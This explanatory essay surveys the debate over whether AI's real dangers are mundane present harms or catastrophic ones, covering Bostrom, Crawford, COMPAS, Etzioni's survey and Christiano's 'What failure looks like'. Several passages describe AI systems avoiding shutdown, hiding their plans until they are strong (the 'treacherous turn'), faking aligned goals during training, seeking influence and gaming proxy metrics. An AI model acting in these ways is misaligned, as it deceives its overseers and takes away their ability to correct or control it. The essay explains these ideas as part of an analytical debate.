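# The argument that AI's real dangers are mundane, not dramatic

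## What the argument claims

Since the mid-2010s, journalists, scholars, officials and company executives have often answered warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe by saying that the dangers that matter are ordinary ones: biased decisions, surveillance, error, and the concentration of power in a few companies. A recent example is *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in the US news outlet The Intercept in September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. In it, Natasha Lennard (2026) described talk of existential risk as "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of the technology.

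*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), adopts a definition of *existential risk* as the possibility of an outcome that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found both critics and believers using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" as synonyms, and they themselves limit the term "existential risk" to extinction. A future in which people survive but have lost all say over what happens to them is therefore an existential catastrophe under Kasirzadeh's definition but not under the narrower one.

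*Present harm* is damage to people from AI systems already in use, such as fraud using a cloned voice or a wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match. Lennard's own examples include data centers and AI weapons. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

*Misalignment* is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a harmless case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The fear is that a far more capable system could have a similar gap. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips wipes out humanity without malice, because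 people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Even a harmless-sounding goal offers little reassurance, because avoiding shutdown and gathering resources would help with almost any goal.

### Four claims in one sentence

With the phrase "to not address", Lennard makes a *distraction claim*: talk of catastrophe takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Calling those harms "already known" contrasts them with something not known. This hints at a *probability claim*, that dramatic scenarios are too unlikely or too speculative to act on, though Lennard does not argue for it here. The word "convenient" raises the question of whom the talk suits. The *motive claim* is that companies and their allies talk of catastrophe because it serves their interests. Lennard is ambivalent about this. She sets aside what the executives really believe, but calls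 the timing of their warnings suspicious because opposition to data centers was growing. Finally, she calls the warnings "millenarian" and hears theological overtones in them. This is close to an *imagery claim*, that a danger deserves less belief because it resembles science fiction, though Lennard's comparison is with religion.

The word "convenient" has a further ambiguity. An executive who never meant to address present harms may find talk of extinction a handy excuse. In that case the talk did not cause the neglect, and stopping the talk would not end it. The distraction claim requires harms that somebody would have dealt with if the talk had not got in the way.

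**The probability claim** is empirical, so the evidence for or against it has to come from AI systems and the conditions of their use. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's version. On this account, the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary proof, but it is untestable. Andreessen also considers it contradictory, because it requires a machine clever enough to destroy the world but dim enough to follow a rule blindly.

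The charge that the paperclip story contradicts itself is weaker than the charge that it can't be tested. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently, so the paperclip machine might understand its makers perfectly and still pursue paperclips. Rejecting the thesis means disputing a premise, which doesn't show that the story contradicts itself. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, but parts of the story can be tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three requirements for a loss of control: systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026, it judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities. By September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) could point to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks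 by themselves) that had acted autonomously and maliciously. Such incidents fall far short of showing that catastrophe is likely, but they should affect estimates of its likelihood.

**The distraction claim** is about how editors, funders and legislators behave, so even a perfect forecast of what AI will do wouldn't settle it. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reports a plain version from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. The word "stealing" implies that attention is fixed, so one worry can gain it only if another loses it. That may be true of a newspaper's front page but not of a legislature, which can pass laws on both worries.

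Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms. A critic has to show all three. A quotation from an alarmed executive would not do this, but relevant evidence would include counts of news stories, grants and bills from before and after talk of extinction became common.

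An executive's words and actions matter more for **the motive claim**. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue in their paper *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) that alarm works as marketing, because saying that a product could destroy civilization also tells people how powerful it is. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds a political benefit, favorable regulation. To test the claim, one would want to know whether the speakers believed AI was dangerous before they had anything to sell, whether they say the same in private, and whether they have made real sacrifices because of that belief.

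In testimony on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea that worry about AI is a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its age is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry, but poor evidence about why a particular executive voices it now. Krueger allowed that some may exaggerate to promote a product. A speaker's interests affect how far we should trust their word, but not whether the danger is real.

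**The imagery claim** is the weakest of the four, though it may persuade readers the most. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses talk of AI that improves itself as a way to discuss "sci-fi scenarios" without technical detail. His complaint about missing detail is fair, but it belongs to the probability claim, and the "sci-fi" label adds nothing to it. Films do give people a reason to distrust their own sense of what is likely, since a scene they have watched many times comes easily to mind, but this isn't evidence about what AI will do. To show that resemblance to fiction counts against a forecast, one would have to check whether past forecasts that resembled fiction fared worse than those that did not.

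Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A company might exaggerate a real danger for profit. A sincere scientist might talk about a real danger and draw attention away from a smaller one. A danger might be negligible and the talk about it harmless. Writers combine the claims differently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the prediction that people might be gone within five years and held that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. But he defended the former AI company employee who made the prediction against attacks on his character. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives, but says it takes long-term risks seriously. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in a 2024 interview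 that Swoboda and colleagues quote, both called the destruction of humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that the focus on it draws attention from more important things.

### Boring and minor

The argument also conflates how a harm happens with how bad it is. A "boring" harm happens slowly, through paperwork and routine, with no single dramatic moment, but it isn't necessarily "minor". The table separates the two properties.

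| | **Limited** (society can recover) | **Catastrophic** (no recovery) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A market crash caused by trading programs | AI takeover |
| **Slow** | Wrongful benefit decisions | Gradual disempowerment |

When trading programs react to one another's sales, prices can collapse within minutes. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US shares plunged and then regained most of the loss in little more than half an hour. The crash was dramatic but limited. Wrongful benefit decisions are undramatic. Software flags a claimant in error, an office stops the payments, and the same thing happens to other families, perhaps for years. "Limited" here describes the effect on society as a whole, since the harm to a family that loses its home is serious.

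When most people hear the word "doom", they think of an AI takeover, in which a misaligned system rapidly seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an abrupt takeover with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. The definitions therefore allow an entry in the bottom right-hand cell, though whether gradual disempowerment could really happen is a separate question.

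The argument often moves from the observation that real AI harms are undramatic to the assurance that they will stay manageable, without supporting that step. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, sorts AI risks into "observable" ones, which demand immediate governance, and "speculative" ones, which divert attention to science fiction. This ranks risks by evidence, which is reasonable for some purposes, but it doesn't account for how large each risk is. The same paper names concentrated power as one of the real dangers, and power so concentrated that no court or election could ever break it up would be a catastrophe, even if an undramatic one. *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026), from the Catalan newspaper Ara, goes further. It contrasts the apocalypse of the films with a "low-intensity" extinction already under way, which would be a very large harm to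 call mundane.

People who warn of catastrophe have also made the mistake of assuming that it must be sudden. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, who treats a true existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. If "catastrophic" means "sudden", a slow catastrophe is hard to describe, and a critic who expects nothing sudden may reasonably conclude that nothing catastrophic is coming.

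*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) is a precedent for separating such combined ideas. It showed that the common division of AI research into "near-term" and "long-term" mixed four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. One problem with this, the paper argued, was that researchers might neglect the long-lasting effects of systems already in use, because that topic belonged to neither camp.

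### Likely and important

Present harms are certain, in the sense that they are happening, and it is tempting to conclude that they must come first. But one standard way to measure a risk multiplies the probability of an event by its consequences. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, a medical chatbot gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations, at an average liability cost of $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. The same sum, with invented figures for two failures over a year, separates likelihood from importance:

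- A 90% chance of harming 1,000 people: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 people harmed on average.
- A 1% chance of harming 1,000,000 people: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 people harmed on average.

The likelier failure is 90 times as likely and does less than a tenth of the expected harm.

This arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction. If the second line covers the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all gives 8,000 expected deaths, well above the 900 people harmed in the first line. A one-in-a-billion chance gives eight. The ranking of the two failures therefore depends on whether the true figure is nearer a millionth or a billionth. No one has evidence that could distinguish them, and a tiny probability without evidence is not a reason for a government to reorder its priorities. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. If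 any probability above zero is enough, a stranger can always overcome your doubts by promising a large enough reward.

AI researchers give estimates of the risk that are rough but not tiny. In a 2023 survey described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 researchers responded, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the questions. The survey's organizers had varied the wording to check for this. They also found the same 5% median among respondents who had given the subject little thought, which makes it hard to attribute the figure to a few people already preoccupied with the risk. Axios quoted the view that people who offer these numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", and AI Impacts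 itself advises treating such forecasts as rough estimates that need closer study.

Even a reliable estimate of expected harm would not be enough to set priorities, which also depend on what effort can achieve. An official who knows how to halve the rate of wrongful benefit decisions, but has no idea how to make an AI takeover less likely, has good reason to start with the benefit decisions, even if takeover is the greater danger. If the same official had a cheap and credible way to reduce the chance of takeover, the certainty of the benefit errors would not be a reason to neglect it.

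## 2014 to 2017: the reply to warnings about superintelligence

Much of the argument about mundane dangers began as a reply to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, argued that a superintelligence could plausibly wipe out humanity by default, without anyone intending it. In his view, such a system could take control of any resource on Earth, and almost any goal would give it a reason to do so, as the paperclip story illustrates.

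According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom devised that story to correct a habit, learned from science fiction, of picturing a superintelligence as a very clever math nerd. He also argued that testing might not reveal the problem, because in what he called a "treacherous turn", a system too weak to resist its makers hides its plans until it is strong enough. The Oxford Martin School quotes his summary: "when dumb, smarter is safer; when smart, smarter is more dangerous". If safe and dangerous systems would both behave well in tests, good behavior can't show that a system is safe, and skeptics have little other evidence to offer.

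Famous people soon took up the warning. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Some researchers in the field also thought the underlying technology was plausible. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey in which leading AI scientists expected machines to match people in most professions this century.

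### Too far off, or too stupid

One early reply, the Marginal Revolution blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and collected the views of people who were. One of them, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, objected that the popular dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy". This is a good objection to films in which a clever machine spontaneously develops a will of its own, but a weaker one to Bostrom's story, in which people supply the goal. However, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed researchers who took the danger seriously.

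Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-remembered reply in a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion. The interview is now on Jezebel as *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", though he granted that overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years. He also pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

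Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars assumes that the danger would arrive slowly and visibly. A colony would fill up over generations, and its residents could deal with crowding when they saw it. Superintelligence, as Bostrom describes it, might arrive quickly and conceal the danger, so the research would have to come first. The analogy therefore works only if Ng is right that superintelligence is far off, or if there will be plenty of warning.

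Ng repeated the line in March 2016, and Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he worried more about robots putting people out of work. In a lecture, Etzioni quoted Ng as comparing precautions against superintelligence to "disrupting the space program" to prevent overpopulation on Mars. This changed Ng's explanation of how he spent his own time into a warning that other people's precautions would do damage.

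Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, responded in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* to the fear that computers would grow too clever and seize power. The real trouble, he wrote, was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Taken literally, this is a case for smarter computers. Crawford and Calo (2016) quoted the line in their Nature article *There is a blind spot in AI research* but meant something different, as one of their examples shows. A machine-learning model predicted well which pneumonia patients would develop complications, but it would have had doctors send people with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further care. The model had learned a real pattern, and a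 more powerful model with the same records could have learned it too. The remedy was for someone to ask how the hospital had produced the records.

### Crawford and the risk score

In June 2016, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, argued in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that warnings about superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems" AI was already causing. She wrote that the warnings had drawn in millions of dollars and led to a great many conferences. Her main example of an existing problem was discrimination. Software that learns to recognize faces from photographs of mostly white people will do worse on everyone else. She ended by observing that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator", while people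 who already faced bias were under threat now. This may help explain which problems conferences discuss.

Crawford could point to new evidence from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. A month earlier, it had published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in several US states saw the program's scores. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

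| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new charge, share with a higher-risk score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those with a new charge, share with a lower-risk score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share with a new charge | 63% | 59% |

The headline finding, in the first row, was that among defendants who stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered with the kind of comparison in the third row. It argued that the program was fair because a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

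Both sets of figures were right. An invented example shows how this can happen. In one group, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend, and in another, 300 of 1,000 do. In each group, the program flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

- In the first group it flags 500 people, 300 of them correctly. The other 200 are false alarms, out of 500 who did not reoffend: 40%.
- In the second group it flags 300 people, 180 of them correctly. The other 120 are false alarms, out of 700 who did not reoffend: about 17%.

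Nobody has treated the groups differently in designing the program, and a flag means the same in both. The false alarms still fall much more heavily on the first group. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, then

false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

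When *p* differs between groups, *v*, *m* and the false-alarm rate cannot all be equal unless the predictions are perfect. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result soon after the investigation, and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues independently proved a closely related one. More accurate software would reduce the conflict, but someone would still have to decide which kind of equality matters most in a courtroom. New charges are also an imperfect measure of new crimes. If police watch one neighborhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often.

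The investigation gave the critics evidence that a program already in use had misjudged real people, evidence of a kind that the warnings about superintelligence lacked. Reporters could check the program's scores against public records even though Northpointe kept its formula secret. The investigation established that a present harm deserved attention, but it had no bearing on whether a more capable system might one day be dangerous.

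In October 2016 Crawford wrote the Nature article with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. The "blind spot" of its title was the lack of agreed methods for assessing AI's lasting effects on people, even though hospitals, courts and employers were already using it. Crawford and Calo described three usual responses: companies fixed problems after a public outcry, designers tried to build users' values into products, and commentators discussed thought experiments. They called all three valuable but insufficient. They objected to thought experiments about the "trolley problem", in which a driverless car must choose whom to kill, as well as those about the robot apocalypse. They argued that the trolley problem offers little help with larger questions, such as whether the money for driverless cars should go to public transport. They proposed a "social-systems analysis" that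 would consider everyone a system affects, from its conception to its regulation, and draw on law, sociology and history as well as computer science.

Crawford and Calo's article opened by blaming fears about the future for distracting researchers. The evidence for this is thin. They wrote that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate", but did not count articles, grants or researchers. They also observed that many researchers who rejected the idea of runaway machine intelligence still supported putting barely tested systems into social institutions. This counts against the charge, because fear of superintelligence can't have distracted people who did not share it. Enthusiasm for the technology, which the article also mentions, more likely explains their support.

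### Two official reports

The argument reached policymakers in the same months. In September 2016 a panel of seventeen experts, including Etzioni and Calo, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to in the near future. It added that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

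The finding about an imminent threat fits the panel's task, which was to describe life in a typical North American city up to 2030, leaving out military uses. But "probably even possible" is a claim about all time, and the panel offered no argument for it. The panel also warned that if society met AI mainly with fear, the resulting missteps could slow the technology or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe. On present harms, it called for more public and private money to study AI's social effects, and for removing legal obstacles for outsiders who examine companies' systems for bias.

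The White House followed in October with the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The committee held that tackling today's security, privacy and safety problems was the best preparation for worse ones, provided that the government also paid for research on longer-term capabilities.

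Unlike Crawford, the committee treated work on present harms as a way to prepare for later dangers, an idea that safety researchers developed further after 2018. But this reasoning applies only to some policies. Training officials to evaluate software makes sense whether or not the fears are justified. Limiting how powerful a system a company may build makes sense mainly if they are, and the committee could set such measures aside because it expected decades of delay. Its confidence in that delay is hard to reconcile with a survey later in the same report, in which half of the AI researchers who answered gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. The committee called those forecasts highly uncertain.

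Before the report came out, 161 people and organizations sent in comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, reproduced some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI depend on machines becoming sentient, though Bostrom's argument does not require this. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted "fanciful doomsday scenarios" kept out of serious discussion of an "existing, mundane, and beneficial technology". Crawford also wanted the conversation to return to existing technology, but her reason was that she thought it was doing harm. People could therefore dismiss doomsday scenarios to argue either for closer scrutiny of AI or for leaving it alone.

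The AAAI, the main US association of AI researchers, combined the two worries in its submission. It wrote that most researchers were skeptical of superintelligence, but that AI systems could already act faster and on a larger scale than people could monitor, and that the government should consider limiting their speed and scale. President Barack Obama shared Ng's assumption about warning time. In a Wired interview quoted by MIRI, he said that if general intelligence was three or five decades away, later generations would "be able to see it coming".

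### Etzioni's survey

In September 2016 Etzioni used a survey to argue in MIT Technology Review that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI had sent an anonymous questionnaire that March to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers honored for a long record of significant work. The AAAI gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty of them (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

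Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had not asked about danger. Russell himself had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted a prominent researcher who was worried as unworried. Bostrom's case also did not depend on an early date, and his book states that "it is no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near. They noted that the same answers could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

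The survey shows that few of those who replied expected superintelligence soon, but not how sure they were. A researcher who saw a 40% chance of it within 25 years and a 60% chance of a later date would reasonably tick "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in 2600. More than half of the fellows did not reply, and their views may have differed. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni also described the survey question as being about a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense". That is a lower standard than the one in the questionnaire, and researchers might expect AI to meet it sooner.

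Dafoe and Russell had better evidence on danger, though it was not strong. Bostrom had earlier approached the 100 most-cited AI researchers for a survey. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure covers both existential catastrophe and lesser harms, so it does not show that most respondents feared extinction.

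Their main argument, which did not depend on a survey, was that a danger more than 25 years away can still require work now, as climate change does. They recalled that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The example shows that an expert's dismissal can quickly prove wrong, but not how often this happens, and the many dismissals that proved correct are less famous.

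Etzioni's reply, which the magazine printed below theirs, was conciliatory. He apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and all three agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. In *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), Etzioni called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. The two sides still disagreed about whether to start work on the risk early.

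### Their claims and their forecasts

Ng and Domingos made the probability claim, Ng about timing and Domingos about which kind of failure we face. Crawford and Calo made the distraction claim and took no position on whether superintelligence was possible. Crawford's remark about affluent white men resembles the motive claim, but she was describing how a comfortable life shapes people's fears and did not accuse anyone of seeking profit. The AI100 panel made both the probability claim and the imagery claim by contrasting its findings with the movies. The White House committee made only a cautious probability claim. Etzioni made nearly all of these claims. He called existential risks "decades away if not centuries away", told Scientific American that they should not distract from jobs and weapons, asked whether readers would rather trust researchers or Hollywood, and joked that Hawking had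 perhaps grown bored with black holes.

Several of the forecasts behind the probability claim have failed. In that same interview Etzioni noted that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can. More than 780 teams had competed to build software for an eighth-grade science test, and none scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions. Three years later a program from his own institute scored above 90% on questions of that kind. The AI100 panel thought each application would take years of specialized work to build, and expected people to keep the advantage in complex reasoning and creative work. A single general-purpose model now translates, writes software and does original mathematics. Ng was right that machines learn differently from people, and they still need far more text, but they became good translators anyway. His estimate in Stanford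 News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years now looks far too long.

The same panel overestimated progress in transport, expecting self-driving cars to be commonplace soon and traffic jams to become obsolete by 2030. The fellows who gave superintelligence no chance within 10 years were right, because the decade ended in March 2026 without a system that far surpassed the best people in practically every field. The White House's 20-year forecast runs until 2036.

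Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is still sound, but it is less reassuring than it was, because companies have since built agents that act for long periods without supervision. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists developments that he later said should change people's minds, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that formulate their own learning problems. Crawford and Calo had asked how anyone would know what AI was doing to the people subject to its decisions. They had not forecast what AI would be able to do, and their question became more pressing as the systems improved and more institutions adopted them.

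## 2018 to 2022: safety researchers describe undramatic catastrophes

Etzioni and the AI100 panel had pointed to Hollywood's robots as a reason not to worry. Some of the people who did worry about catastrophe also thought Hollywood showed the wrong kind of disaster, and that anyone who prepared only for that kind would miss the others. Between 2018 and 2021 they described several catastrophes in which most of the steps look like ordinary business.

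### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) criticized research on existential risk for concentrating on single events that could kill everyone directly, such as a nuclear war or a superintelligence with the wrong goal. They accepted Bostrom's account of which outcomes would count as existential catastrophes, but disagreed about how those outcomes might come about. They argued that slow combinations of smaller failures could also cause them, and might be more likely to do so than a single event.

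They borrowed their method from the study of natural disasters, which treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The *hazard* is the external source of danger, *vulnerability* is a weakness in the society it strikes, and *exposure* is the point of contact between them. In their example, the hazard is an earthquake and the vulnerability is a city that cannot withstand one. The exposure comes from building that city in an earthquake zone, since the same earthquake under an empty desert would harm nobody.

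Most of the paper is about vulnerabilities and exposures that societies have created for themselves. The world depends on a few staple crops, so one engineered disease could destroy much of its food. Nobody has built a system that warns of supervolcano eruptions. Intelligence agencies find flaws in the software that runs power stations and keep them secret for later use. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans although it knew the location was unsafe, because people wanted to live there for reasons other than survival.

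Because the three factors multiply, halving a society's vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard, and a small hazard can do great damage to a fragile society. Liu and colleagues support this with studies of fallen civilizations, some of which collapsed after minor shocks. That evidence is weaker for existential risk, since those collapses were regional and people elsewhere carried on. They answer that separate civilizations have merged into one, so a collapse could spread everywhere. This makes a global collapse easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that nobody would recover.

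On AI, they argued that superintelligence would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe but was not necessary for one. AI surveillance might catch somebody engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find people to repress, or reveal where a rival keeps its nuclear weapons, which might tempt someone to strike first. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might make people so distrustful that governments could no longer cooperate against any large danger. The argument about nuclear weapons has a definite mechanism, so it is stronger than the argument about distrust, which could apply to almost anything the public dislikes.

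The scheme also works better as a checklist than as a calculation. Liu and colleagues put no numbers on the three factors. They also list AI as a vulnerability in one table and an exposure in another, and call it a hazard in the text.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

AI policy analysts had meanwhile settled on two kinds of danger. *Misuse* is a person using AI unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. An *accident* is an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a driverless car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding *structure*, meaning the incentives and pressures on the people who make decisions.

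Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If changing one person's behavior would have left the risk about the same, the cause is probably structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

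AI can make war more likely by changing the conditions under which countries make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If AI made submarines and missiles much easier to track, a country that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to attack early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

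Structure can also cause failures that look like accidents. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit, and better vision software would not have removed either pressure.

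Crawford and Calo had taken a similar approach in 2016, when they asked how a hospital had produced its records as well as what its software had learned from them. The structural view brings such questions into the study of catastrophe. It also covers monopoly, unemployment and the loss of privacy, which critics of doomsday talk often name as the real dangers. But nearly every failure has some structural cause, including accidents such as the Uber crash. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warned that a category of risks whose structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. It is more useful to look for structural causes in every case than to treat structural risk as a third category.

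### Christiano's whimper and bang

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, published an essay called *What failure looks like*. He wrote that failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Both parts of his alternative describe what might happen if researchers failed to make AI systems try to do what people want. His median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

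Christiano called the first part "going out with a whimper". A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use trial and error in the same way to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because it would take years to learn whether she had helped to create the society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to make people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure and to help much less with other goals.

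People would give AI systems stand-ins for what they really wanted, such as reported crime for safety or survey answers for happiness. A stand-in that works well enough when pursued lightly can fail when a powerful system pursues it. One reader of the essay imagined a system told to reduce crime that makes the crime report form longer so that fewer people fill it in. The same reader also imagined a system that controls traffic lights and sends drivers around in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam.

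An official would soon notice the longer form and shorten it. Christiano expected repairs like this to work for a while. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to find the faults themselves. They would hand that job to AI as well, and that AI would again pursue something measurable. A government that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. For a time people would really get richer, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. In the end people would lose the ability to steer society, and at no point would everyone agree that they had lost it.

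In the second part, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence, by which Christiano meant control over resources of any kind, including armies. Training tries huge numbers of variations on a system and keeps those that score well. A variation that sought influence would score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence, so its score would not distinguish it from a system that simply wanted to do the job. Christiano thought such systems might be common, since many different goals give a reason to seek influence and the intended goal is a narrow target. He also saw some hope that, because training changes a system gradually, it might instill roughly the right goal before the system was clever enough to fake one. He did not know how often each outcome would happen.

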